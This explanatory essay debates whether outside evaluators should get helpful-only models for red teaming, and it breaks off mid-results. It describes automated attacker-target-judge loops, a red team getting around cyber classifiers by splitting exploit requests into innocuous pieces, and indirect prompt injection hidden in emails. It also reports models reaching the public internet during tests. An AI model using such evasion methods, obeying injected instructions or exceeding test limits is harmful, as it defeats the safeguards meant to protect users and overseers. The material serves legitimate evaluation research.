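# Should evaluators get helpful-only models for red teaming?

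## What helpful-only models are and how evaluators use them

A helpful-only model is an AI model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make these versions alongside the ones they sell but do not release them to the public. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak defences, want them for two purposes. First, when a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester learns little about whether it could have done the task. Second, much testing now uses one AI model to attack another, which fails if the attacking model refuses. People disagree about whether vetted evaluators outside the companies should also have helpful-only models, because the same models would help someone who wanted a dangerous task done.

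OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines helpful-only models as ones that "answer any request, even if the request is harmful". OpenAI produces this behaviour through post-training, the second stage of building a model.

### How developers build a model and what they put around it

In pretraining, the first half of the process, the developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and continues any passage fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

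Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In instruction training, the developer trains the model on requests and good responses to them until it answers questions and carries out tasks. Refusal training uses the same method for requests that the developer judges harmful, teaching the model to decline or steer towards something safer. Both can be part of one process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a long test report published with the models, describes a single post-training process meant to produce an assistant that acts on a written statement of values.

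A useful helpful-only model has instruction training but no refusal training, so a developer has to make one deliberately rather than just stop training early. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that models without post-training are harder to use, less helpful and generally do not show the full extent of what they can do. It adds that versions without safety measures are non-standard, that a developer may not have one available, and that producing one takes separate technical work.

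Refusal training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so every copy of the weights includes it. The other safeguards are outside the model, in the service through which people use it. The service usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. It also has classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs two classifiers in sequence. The first is a probe that takes little compute. It reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to the second, a separate language model. The results from both determine whether to block the conversation. The company also does account monitoring, in which staff and software look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and investigate the accounts behind them.

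### One harmless question at each layer

The question "How do I kill an orphaned child process?" sounds appalling, but it is only about stopping a running program that another program started. Researchers collect harmless prompts like this one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* presents a benchmark that pairs them with similar-sounding unsafe prompts, to test for both excessive caution and unsafe compliance.

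If a user asks how to kill a child process, a model fresh from pretraining might respond with three more questions about processes, since on the web one forum question often follows another. After instruction training, it gives the command that stops the process. After refusal training it should still give the command, though a clumsily trained model may refuse because the question contains the words "kill" and "child". Outside the model, the probe might flag the question as a matter of computer security, and the second classifier should then let it through. If it doesn't, the user gets no answer from this model, even though the model would have given one. Account monitoring would hardly register a single question like this. A helpful-only model gives the command, and would answer a similarly worded unsafe question just as readily.

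With recent models, the classifiers seem more likely than the model itself to block a harmless question. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects with the production classifiers off, and measured a refusal rate of 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% on its consumer site. The company writes that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses out of caution. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers the preceding generation, reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions and counts sessions rather than prompts, so it can't be compared directly with the refusal rates.

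A refusal is text that the model writes, whereas a block comes from separate software and can interrupt the model halfway through a good answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three signals that developers who build on Claude can get: an error code when the input fails a validation check, ordinary text when the model itself declines, and a stop signal when a classifier steps in. The stop signal is confusingly labeled "refusal", although it marks a block. It also arrives as a successful response, so a test script that checks only for errors will miss it.

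On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request to Fable 5.1 that the classifiers flag. The classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test that Anthropic tried, and Fable 5.1's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. An outsider who tried to measure Fable 5.1's hacking ability through the public service would have measured Opus 4.8's ability instead.

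Some evaluators now distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by the service that provides it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, makes this distinction in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces its safety index. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, locally and without classifiers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 141 biology research prompts to 19 models and compared how often each declined. Anthropic's models declined unusually often, which the abstract attributes to the route through which they were accessed rather than to their weights.

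### Four versions that people confuse

"A model without safeguards" can mean at least four things, and even a developer can use the phrase loosely. On a single page, Anthropic describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, although the two differ in the way that matters to an evaluator.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, which include the effects of refusal training. Anthropic tested this shared model on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the production safeguards off and no system prompt, and 94.67% of the responses did nothing to further the harm. Turning off the classifiers removes their blocks but not the refusals the model learned in training. The model with its classifiers off is the second of the four versions in the table below, and the easiest to mistake for the first.

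| Version | Refusal training | Blocking classifiers | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Absent or removed | Depends on how the developer serves it | The developer |
| Deployed model with classifiers off | Intact | Off | The developer |
| Permissive variant | Intact, or looser in one field | Looser in one field, or off there | The developer, for approved users |
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | Removed after release | None, unless the user adds some | Anyone with the weights |

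A permissive variant is a product offered to approved customers. Anthropic sells Mythos to vetted organisations with some of the biology or cybersecurity safeguards relaxed, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the newest pair are still one model under two sets of safeguards. (Mythos with its cyber classifiers off belongs in two rows of the table because it is both a test configuration and a product.) OpenAI's counterpart is a model that it trained for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a system that finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities within limits the researcher sets. The company still monitors it for misuse and blocks high-risk activity. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small number of approved customers.

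Permissive variants still refuse some requests, sometimes even in the field for which the developer loosened them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. Looser rules on software vulnerabilities also don't help an evaluator who studies a different field, such as propaganda campaigns.

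The fourth version doesn't require the developer's permission. Once a company has published a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody vets those users or monitors what they do with it. OpenAI treated such retraining as practically certain when it released its gpt-oss models. Before the launch, it adversarially retrained them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of them, and it asked outside assessors to review the method.

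Even the first version can fall short of being fully helpful. The helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions. A developer can also put a helpful-only model behind its usual classifiers, which will still block some requests. Without blocking classifiers, the model is unrestricted, and the dispute is over whether to release this unrestricted model to outsiders.

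### Target, attacker and judge

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before somebody else does. Red teaming with AI models involves three roles. The target is the model under test, the attacker writes the attacks, and the judge, which may be a model or a plain program, determines whether an attack worked. A helpful-only model can fill any of these roles, but the case for using one is much stronger in some than in others.

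Evaluators use a helpful-only model as a target to measure dangerous capability, which is the main reason developers make such versions. Safeguards can fail if someone finds a way around them or steals the weights. To judge how bad that would be, a developer has to know what the model can do without safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues argue for testing the model before the developer adds safety measures, so that the developer can judge its baseline risk.

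For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in chemical and biological defence try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They mostly used a helpful-only snapshot, because refusals tended to lower scores in this kind of test. The experts rated the help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time, and no expert gave a 4. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI similarly invited specialists to run biological scenarios they had devised on a helpful-only model, and asked them how much more the answers would help a novice than an expert like themselves.

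The value of a helpful-only model is clearest when a developer runs the same test on it and on the fully trained model. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, which is reassuring about the released model but doesn't show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require, so only its result could support a claim that the model lacked the ability.

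The helpful-only model is still a proxy for the released model. In the biology work, Anthropic's testers used an earlier snapshot than the one it released. Anthropic warns that some flaws they found, such as invented dose figures and tenfold errors, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

The second role is the attacker in automated red teaming, which Ahmad and colleagues define as using AI models or templates to generate hostile inputs, sometimes with classifiers grading the results. In Anthropic's in-house version, called rewind-attacker, a helpful-only model is instructed to act as a human red teamer and given a goal to reach inside a sealed test environment. It can call the target up to 400 times. Whenever the safeguards block it, it is notified and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try another approach. An automated check then determines whether the attack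 achieved its goal, and the attack success rate is the share of tasks on which it did. An attacker with ordinary refusal training may refuse to write the attack, in which case the run doesn't test the safeguards. Using a helpful-only model is one way to avoid this problem, but evaluators can also train a model to attack. The security firm Gray Swan, for example, tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, an attacker it had trained on a range of red-teaming strategies.

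Evaluators may also want a helpful-only model to judge harmful outputs, because a judge that refuses to grade some of them leaves gaps in the results. This is the weakest of the three arguments for helpful-only models, and many evaluators manage without such a judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* documents a version of HarmBench, a widely used test of refusals, in which a purpose-built classifier marks each reply as safe or unsafe. For ExploitGym, a benchmark of working software exploits, Anthropic used the model under test to check whether each exploit relied on the intended flaw. When success leaves a trace, such as a secret file copied out of a locked directory, a few lines of code can check for it.

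### Why tests of the safeguards need the deployed version

Testing a helpful-only model doesn't show whether a product's safeguards work. The model has no refusals to overcome, and an unrestricted model has no classifiers either, so a successful attack on one is not evidence that the attack would work on the product. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs between the options. Models with partial safety measures let evaluators test refusals but do not represent what the public will get. Only the released system has the full set of defences, including policy enforcement and misuse detection, but by then the public already has access to it.

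The outside firms that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards therefore worked on the safeguarded model. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get one by splitting the job into innocuous pieces and having a second, less capable model supply the decisive steps. Testing a helpful-only model would not have shown which requests the filters let through.

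Automated tests of safeguards often need both the helpful-only and the safeguarded version of a model at once. In rewind-attacker, the helpful-only model attacks Fable 5.1, which has its safeguards on.

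## Three views on giving evaluators unrestricted models

When Anthropic runs rewind-attacker, it has both models the test requires, but an outside evaluator usually has only the safeguarded one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders' access depends on each developer's discretion and is often limited to an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers.

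Some researchers and government testers want vetted evaluators to get helpful-only models by default. Developers have mostly wanted to decide case by case, and to offer less access where that is enough. A third view is that unrestricted versions should never leave the developer, or that the developer shouldn't keep them at all. Almost nobody defends this view in public, though people who hold the other two have written about the worries behind it.

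### Access by default

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has made the most direct request for helpful-only models. Its list of what independent evaluators need, reproduced in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, includes a "Helpful Only" version of the model alongside the "Helpful, Honest and Harmless" version, which has refusal training. With both, a tester can make the kind of comparison Anthropic made when it tested Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns.

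Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to helpful-only models as part of the minimum. They sort outside access into three levels, put helpful-only variants in the lowest, and believe that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already expects roughly that much. The levels rank access by how far an evaluator can see into a model. Someone who sends prompts to a helpful-only model and reads the answers learns little about how the developer built it, whereas someone who also receives the probabilities that the model assigned to each word may be able to work out parts of its architecture. Helpful-only access would rank near the top if the levels measured how much harm the answers could do, and much of the dispute is about which of these rankings matters.

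One view is that evaluators should get unrestricted models by default, because safeguards may be bypassed or the weights stolen. A company may also relax its filters later, as Anthropic already does for approved customers. If a developer argues that its model is safe to release because classifiers catch dangerous biology requests, the argument holds only as long as the classifiers work. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an auditor who wants an upper bound on a system's risk has to examine versions without guardrails. They name helpful-only models as a way to study the worst case.

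Large developers make that measurement themselves, but Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

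The Boeing case supports independent scrutiny in general better than it supports helpful-only access in particular, because an inspector can keep a company honest by watching its tests without running any. Justifying helpful-only access requires the further claim that outsiders will find problems the company's own testers miss. Penetration testing, in which a firm hires people to break into its own network, is a better analogy for that claim. Brundage and colleagues write that it can reveal critical vulnerabilities that even highly qualified in-house teams have overlooked.

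Working for a different organisation doesn't make a tester independent either. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for auditing, and the auditor failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American corporate history. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess and no heavy dependence on any one client. The same worry applies to their own proposal, since some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would receive the access. (Developers have the opposite interest, of course, and say less about it.)

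A third argument for default access is that a model may score low because it refused, even though it has the ability being tested. Charnock and colleagues want to reduce such false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* makes a similar point when it says, "Capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them". Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI is discussing the software that testers build around a model, but the point applies equally to refusals. Charnock and colleagues add that wider access can also reduce false positives, which could benefit developers, because testers with more time and context can rerun tests before they report that a model is dangerous.

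Even writers who favor access by default accept limits on it. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportionate to the risk and to the confidence the audit is meant to provide, so a routine audit might not involve a helpful-only model. They would also shift the burden of proof to the company. If it refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

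No one in this camp proposes giving the weights to anyone who asks. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which the model stays on the developer's servers, evaluators' accounts expire automatically, and logs record what evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues add monitored devices, work on company premises, and legal penalties for auditors who mishandle what they see. They also want a tiered accreditation programme, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation.

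Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its risks. Their reason is that companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. But the companies volunteered for the narrower access they currently grant. This shows that they think the narrower access is worthwhile, but they may not think the same of helpful-only access.

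By autumn 2026 some evaluators were asking for much more than a helpful-only model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access equivalent to an employee's. The organisation, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent security incident involving the software company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A helpful-only copy of the finished model would not have helped catch it. Evaluators can use such a copy to learn what a model can do, but Apollo Research is more concerned with what a company's models do when outsiders aren't observing them.

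### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made an earlier form of the independence argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asking for much less on behalf of researchers who had no special access. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent study of most sensitive flaws. Researchers had lost their accounts without warning or any chance to appeal, and some feared lawsuits if they published what they found.

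Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would legally protect people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would stop moderating or suspending their accounts for that work. Since a criminal can claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to contest the decision.

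The proposal covered publicly released models only. It would have let researchers attack safeguards but left the safeguards in place, so they would still have faced models that refused requests. Even so, it anticipated much of the present argument. Longpre and colleagues quoted a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil-society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They also objected to companies choosing their own testers. They reported a strong impression, based on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, that people who knew OpenAI employees had better access to its research programmes. That is thin evidence about OpenAI, but people still suggest that someone other than the developer should vet testers.

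Some of the researchers' complaints suggested a use for helpful-only models without naming them. The researchers often wanted to study a model before and after safety training. When a closed system gave no answer, they also found it hard to tell whether a filter had blocked the prompt, the model had declined, or the interface had cut off the reply.

### Deciding case by case

OpenAI gives the fullest account of developer discretion. By default, it provides outside assessors with models that are public or ready for production. It provides deeper access, including to helpful-only models, when the evaluations "necessitate it". It did so for GPT-5, when organisations that worked on cybersecurity and biosafety tested versions with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI and AISI may therefore agree about many cases in practice, but they differ over who decides what an evaluation requires.

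There are good reasons to leave that decision with the developer. Many evaluations gain nothing from a helpful-only model, and a test of a product's safeguards has to use the product. Each grant of sensitive access also requires security work, and Charnock and colleagues concede that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. It considers outsiders particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold, or when the work is highly specialised or classified. On this view, a developer should use its limited capacity for sensitive access where the stakes are highest.

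A developer can also let outsiders check its work without giving them the model. OpenAI did this when it adversarially retrained its gpt-oss models. Over several weeks, it shared its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes to the experiments. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. It argues that having the assessors repeat the experiments would have been a poor use of their time, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such retraining.

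That argument is reasonable for large-scale retraining, but it doesn't apply to a helpful-only model that the developer has already made. An evaluator can query one through an API with the same equipment they use for any other model. A reviewer also depends on what the developer tried. An experienced reviewer may notice that a test is missing, but can't say what result it would have produced.

The industry made a broader case for discretion while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice. On 19 December 2024, when the second draft appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment, which EU legislators had already rejected while negotiating the AI Act.

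A longer objection is in the German parliament's lobby register, where companies file the papers they send to the government. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* names no author, but the register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), attributes it to Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

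Microsoft objected to a provision that would require developers to give outside evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering support and computing budget. It wrote that this went far beyond the existing norm, in which developers admit selected assessors under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. For models already on the market, it wanted the Code to recognise other approaches: external research, responsible disclosure of flaws, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

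Microsoft developed the argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the same ministry on 8 April 2025. It read the AI Act as letting developers choose between internal and external testing. It argued that the science of evaluation was immature, that few outsiders were qualified to assess the gravest risks, and that compulsory assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find qualified assessors.

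Neither paper mentions helpful-only models. Microsoft was resisting broad access in general, which would have included access to a helpful-only model. A developer that considers its own staff competent would never meet the condition about expertise, so the proposal does not address the concern about companies evaluating themselves. Microsoft's other suggestion, that outsiders contribute to tests which the developer then runs internally, is more convincing. An evaluator could write the questions and the developer could put them to a helpful-only model, so nobody new would gain access to it. But the evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran the right model properly, and could not easily follow up on a surprising answer.

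OpenAI also reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. An excerpt from its contracts treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, including versions that the company hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Since OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only models, an assessor who finds something alarming in one would apparently need the company's permission to publish it.

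Deep access doesn't remove this control. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, high-level access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could state whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercial or competitive rather than a fear of misuse, and it would apply to many reports that didn't involve a helpful-only model.

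Developers have recently moved towards giving evaluators more access, but they still choose who gets it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR and names two other evaluators the company works with. Anthropic's own testers use helpful-only snapshots, so equivalent access would presumably include them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence.

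### Keeping unrestricted versions in-house

No prominent developer, evaluator or academic seems to argue outright that outsiders should never have a helpful-only model. There is still a serious case for that position, but it draws on security concerns raised by people who reach milder conclusions, several of whom favour wide access.

Each new person or organisation given a helpful-only model could make a mistake, suffer a break-in or turn out to be untrustworthy. Charnock and colleagues themselves write that an evaluator who wanted to carry out a cyberattack could use a helpful-only model for assistance, though they consider this an extreme case. Restricting the evaluator to an API doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator needs only the model's answers, not its weights. Honest evaluators can cause trouble too. OpenAI has reported incidents in which its models reached the public internet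 during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards.

The total risk grows with the number of organisations holding the model, even when each is fairly safe. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious leak or misuse. With one holder, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1%. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and real holders are neither equally careful nor wholly independent. A developer with many staff who can reach the model may also add more risk than a small evaluator with two cleared testers. Still, a security officer might approve each application on its merits and be uneasy about the combined risk.

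Theft is a separate worry, and it depends more on how the developer provides access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for letting outsiders examine the inner workings of models. They complain that current external testing mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". But they warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft and tampering, with nation-states among the likely attackers. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but think this isn't feasible yet. Someone who wanted to keep unrestricted models in-house could accept all of this and still conclude that deeper access should wait.

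Another difficulty is that nobody yet has both the authority and the standards to decide which evaluators deserve trust. Microsoft told the German government in April 2025 that no standards existed for judging the readiness and quality of outside assessors. Much of that gap remained in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Advocates of wider access implicitly agree, since Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities to take on the task.

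Tlaie and Farrell regard the missing institutions as a reason to hurry. Early practices become industry norms, they argue, so a long delay could entrench opaque arrangements. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and high-stakes applications. A defender of the in-house position would reply that these are the models for which a mistake in vetting would do the most harm, and that the licensing body should be built before evaluators get access. But a licensing body with no evaluators to supervise gains no experience. Limited trials with a few trusted organisations look like the natural compromise, and developers have in effect begun to run them.

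Results can be dangerous even when the evaluator is trustworthy. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, methods for getting more out of a model, or weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic similarly says it withholds some safety information from the public because it could be useful to malicious actors. A would-be attacker who reads that a model can complete a certain dangerous task also learns that the task is worth attempting. This is mainly an argument about publication, however, since the developer's own test results contain the same hazards and a company can let an evaluator see everything while restricting what appears in public. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some secrecy, but believe they fall far short of explaining how little companies disclose.

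The most radical form of the position holds that the developer shouldn't keep an unrestricted model either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives a reason for this view but doesn't draw that conclusion. It warns that employees or contractors with privileged access may misuse, steal or maliciously alter internal models, possibly in collaboration with foreign governments or criminal organisations. It also reports that helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, existed alongside the standard model during training, and that Anthropic used one in a trial that tested help with virology protocols. Vetting outsiders doesn't prevent misuse by an insider who already has access to such a snapshot.

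If helpful-only models were abolished, however, the developer would lose its best means of measuring what its model can do without safeguards, as well as the attacker it uses in tools like rewind-attacker. The security gain would also be limited, because a thief who copied the ordinary weights could retrain them to remove the refusals, as people already do with open-weight models. Deleting the helpful-only version would mainly stop insiders who can query a model but can't steal or retrain one. The developer could get much of that benefit by making the version for a particular test, limiting who can use it, and deleting it afterwards.

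### Four questions that divide them

The demand for default access to helpful-only models rests heavily on the belief that refusals greatly distort results. If evaluators can recognise refusals and correct for them, or if models rarely refuse realistic test tasks, then the ordinary model gives nearly the same results and the rest of the dispute matters much less. The amount of distortion may also differ between a model under test and a model that writes attacks on another, and most of the arguments above are about the model under test.

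When the distortion is large, case-by-case discretion is most attractive if something other than a helpful-only model can usually remove it. The alternatives include permissive variants, open-weight models without refusals, and tests that the developer runs on an evaluator's behalf. An open-weight model might work well as an attacker, but testing it doesn't show what a different company's model can do. An evaluator who needs that information has fewer alternatives, and most of them require trusting the developer.

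The marginal risk of giving evaluators access is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it. That risk depends on how far the newest helpful-only models surpass the unrestricted models that anyone can download, how many people could use them, and whether those people would get answers through an API or hold the weights. The in-house position is sound only if this risk is high. Its defenders could also point out that even a small probability of a biological catastrophe may outweigh a large improvement in test results.

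Finally, supporters of default access and sceptics disagree about whether licensing can contain the remaining danger. Supporters assume some combination of identity checks, secure facilities, monitoring and penalties can restrict a dangerous model to the people who should have it. Sceptics suspect the checks will let the wrong person through, or become so burdensome that good evaluators give up. No licensing system for helpful-only models has a record to examine, so the closest evidence comes from the licences researchers need to hold dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs.

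## How an attacking model's refusals weaken automated red teaming

When the attacking model in an automated test refuses to write an attack, the target is not tested on that turn. If the test records the turn as a failed attack, the target looks safer than it is. The size of the error depends on how often the attacker refuses and on which topics, and researchers have only begun to measure these.

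### How the loop works

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with introducing the basic setup of attacker, target and judge in 2022, along with two ways of using it. The simpler one is to generate many attacks and keep those that work. The other is to train the attacker on the judge's verdicts so that its attacks improve.

Many newer methods also improve the attack during the test itself. The loop that Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) study in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* runs as follows:

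1. The attacker writes an attack with a given goal, such as getting a customer-service agent to issue a refund that company policy forbids.
2. The target responds. If it is an agent, a model that can use software tools, it may also look up records or send messages.
3. The judge determines whether the attack achieved its goal. If it did, the test ends.
4. If it didn't, a critic works out why. The target may have recognised the request as harmful, or a tool may simply have returned an error.
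5. The attacker uses this diagnosis to write a new attack. The test software resets the environment, and the loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

One model can do several of these jobs, and in many setups the attacker is also the critic.

The attacker can refuse at step 1 or step 5. A refusal at step 2 comes from the target and is the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. An attacker's refusal is missing data, and it becomes a problem when the software counts it as a success for the target.

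### How much refusals lower the score

Suppose that each attack that reaches the target succeeds with probability *p*, that the attacker refuses on each turn with probability *r*, and that there are *K* turns, all independent of one another. The attacker has to write an attack before it can work, so a single turn succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The measured success rate, the share of tasks on which at least one attack works, is then

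1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)^*K*

The table shows what happens when each delivered attack has a 10% chance of success and the attacker gets 10 turns.

| Attacker's refusal rate | Attacks delivered in 10 turns, on average | Measured success | Turns needed to reach 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 65% | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 40% | 21 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 14% | 70 |

The target is equally weak in all three rows. An evaluator who saw only the 14% could easily conclude that the target is robust, when the figure is low because the attacking model refused.

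The last column suggests that refusals of this kind mostly increase the number of turns needed, since seven times as many turns give the same answer. But outsiders may find it hard to get the extra turns, because a customer who sends a commercial model thousands of requests for attacks may lose the account, as some researchers had before Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour.

The formula overstates the damage when some tasks are very easy and the others are impossible. In the extreme case, the target fails on every easy task at the first attack and never fails on the rest. An attacker that refuses 85% of the time but has ten chances per task still writes at least one attack on 80% of tasks. If 40% of the tasks are easy, measured success falls only from 40% to 32%. Real results partly fit this pattern. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large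 Language Models*, attacked three Claude models with several automated methods, using open-weight attacker models that did not refuse. With a method that searches a branching tree of candidate attacks, just over half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step.

The formula may understate the damage in longer searches, because it treats every turn as independent while the loop learns from failed attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its own models. In one experiment, a helpful-only attacker succeeded more often when it refined a single attack in sequence than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. When the attacker refuses a turn, the target produces no response that the attacker could use to improve its next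 attack.

### When refusals cluster

A more serious problem with assuming independence is that developers train models to refuse some topics far more than others, so an attacker's refusals should cluster on the topics the developer considered most dangerous.

Suppose a test covers ten topics, and the attacker refuses everything about the two most dangerous and nothing about the other eight. With the same 10% chance per attack and 10 turns, overall success is 52%, compared with 65% for an attacker that never refuses. This 13-point drop understates the loss, because the 52% averages 65% on eight topics with zero on the two that the evaluator most wanted to know about. Extra turns don't help on those two topics, because the attacker refuses every time.

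Researchers have published little about which kinds of requests attacking models refuse. Kang and colleagues report that refusal rates varied substantially between the areas of work they simulated. In a much smaller experiment, described below, the attacker refused three times, each time on a request for malicious code.

### A target that writes its own attacks

Kang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far on how an attacking model's refusals affect red teaming. They used DTAP-Bench, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle telecoms accounts, office workflows, customer records and code. The attacker either gives the target a malicious instruction (direct misuse) or hides one in something, such as an email, that the target reads during an innocent task (indirect prompt injection). The judge is a program that inspects the simulated system afterwards and counts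 an attack as successful only if the forbidden action, such as issuing a refund, took place.

The same model filled the roles of target, critic and attacker in each comparison, but the session varied. A session is one continuous conversation with its own history. A separate session of the same model starts without the target's history and has only the information that the test software passes to it.

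When separate sessions diagnosed each failure and wrote the next attack, 57.3% of attacks succeeded overall. Success rose to 63.2% when the target's own session diagnosed the failure and a separate session wrote the attack. The target's session diagnosed failures better, apparently because it still had the tool results and reasoning that had led it to resist. Removing the reasoning from its history reduced success by 6 to 17 percentage points.

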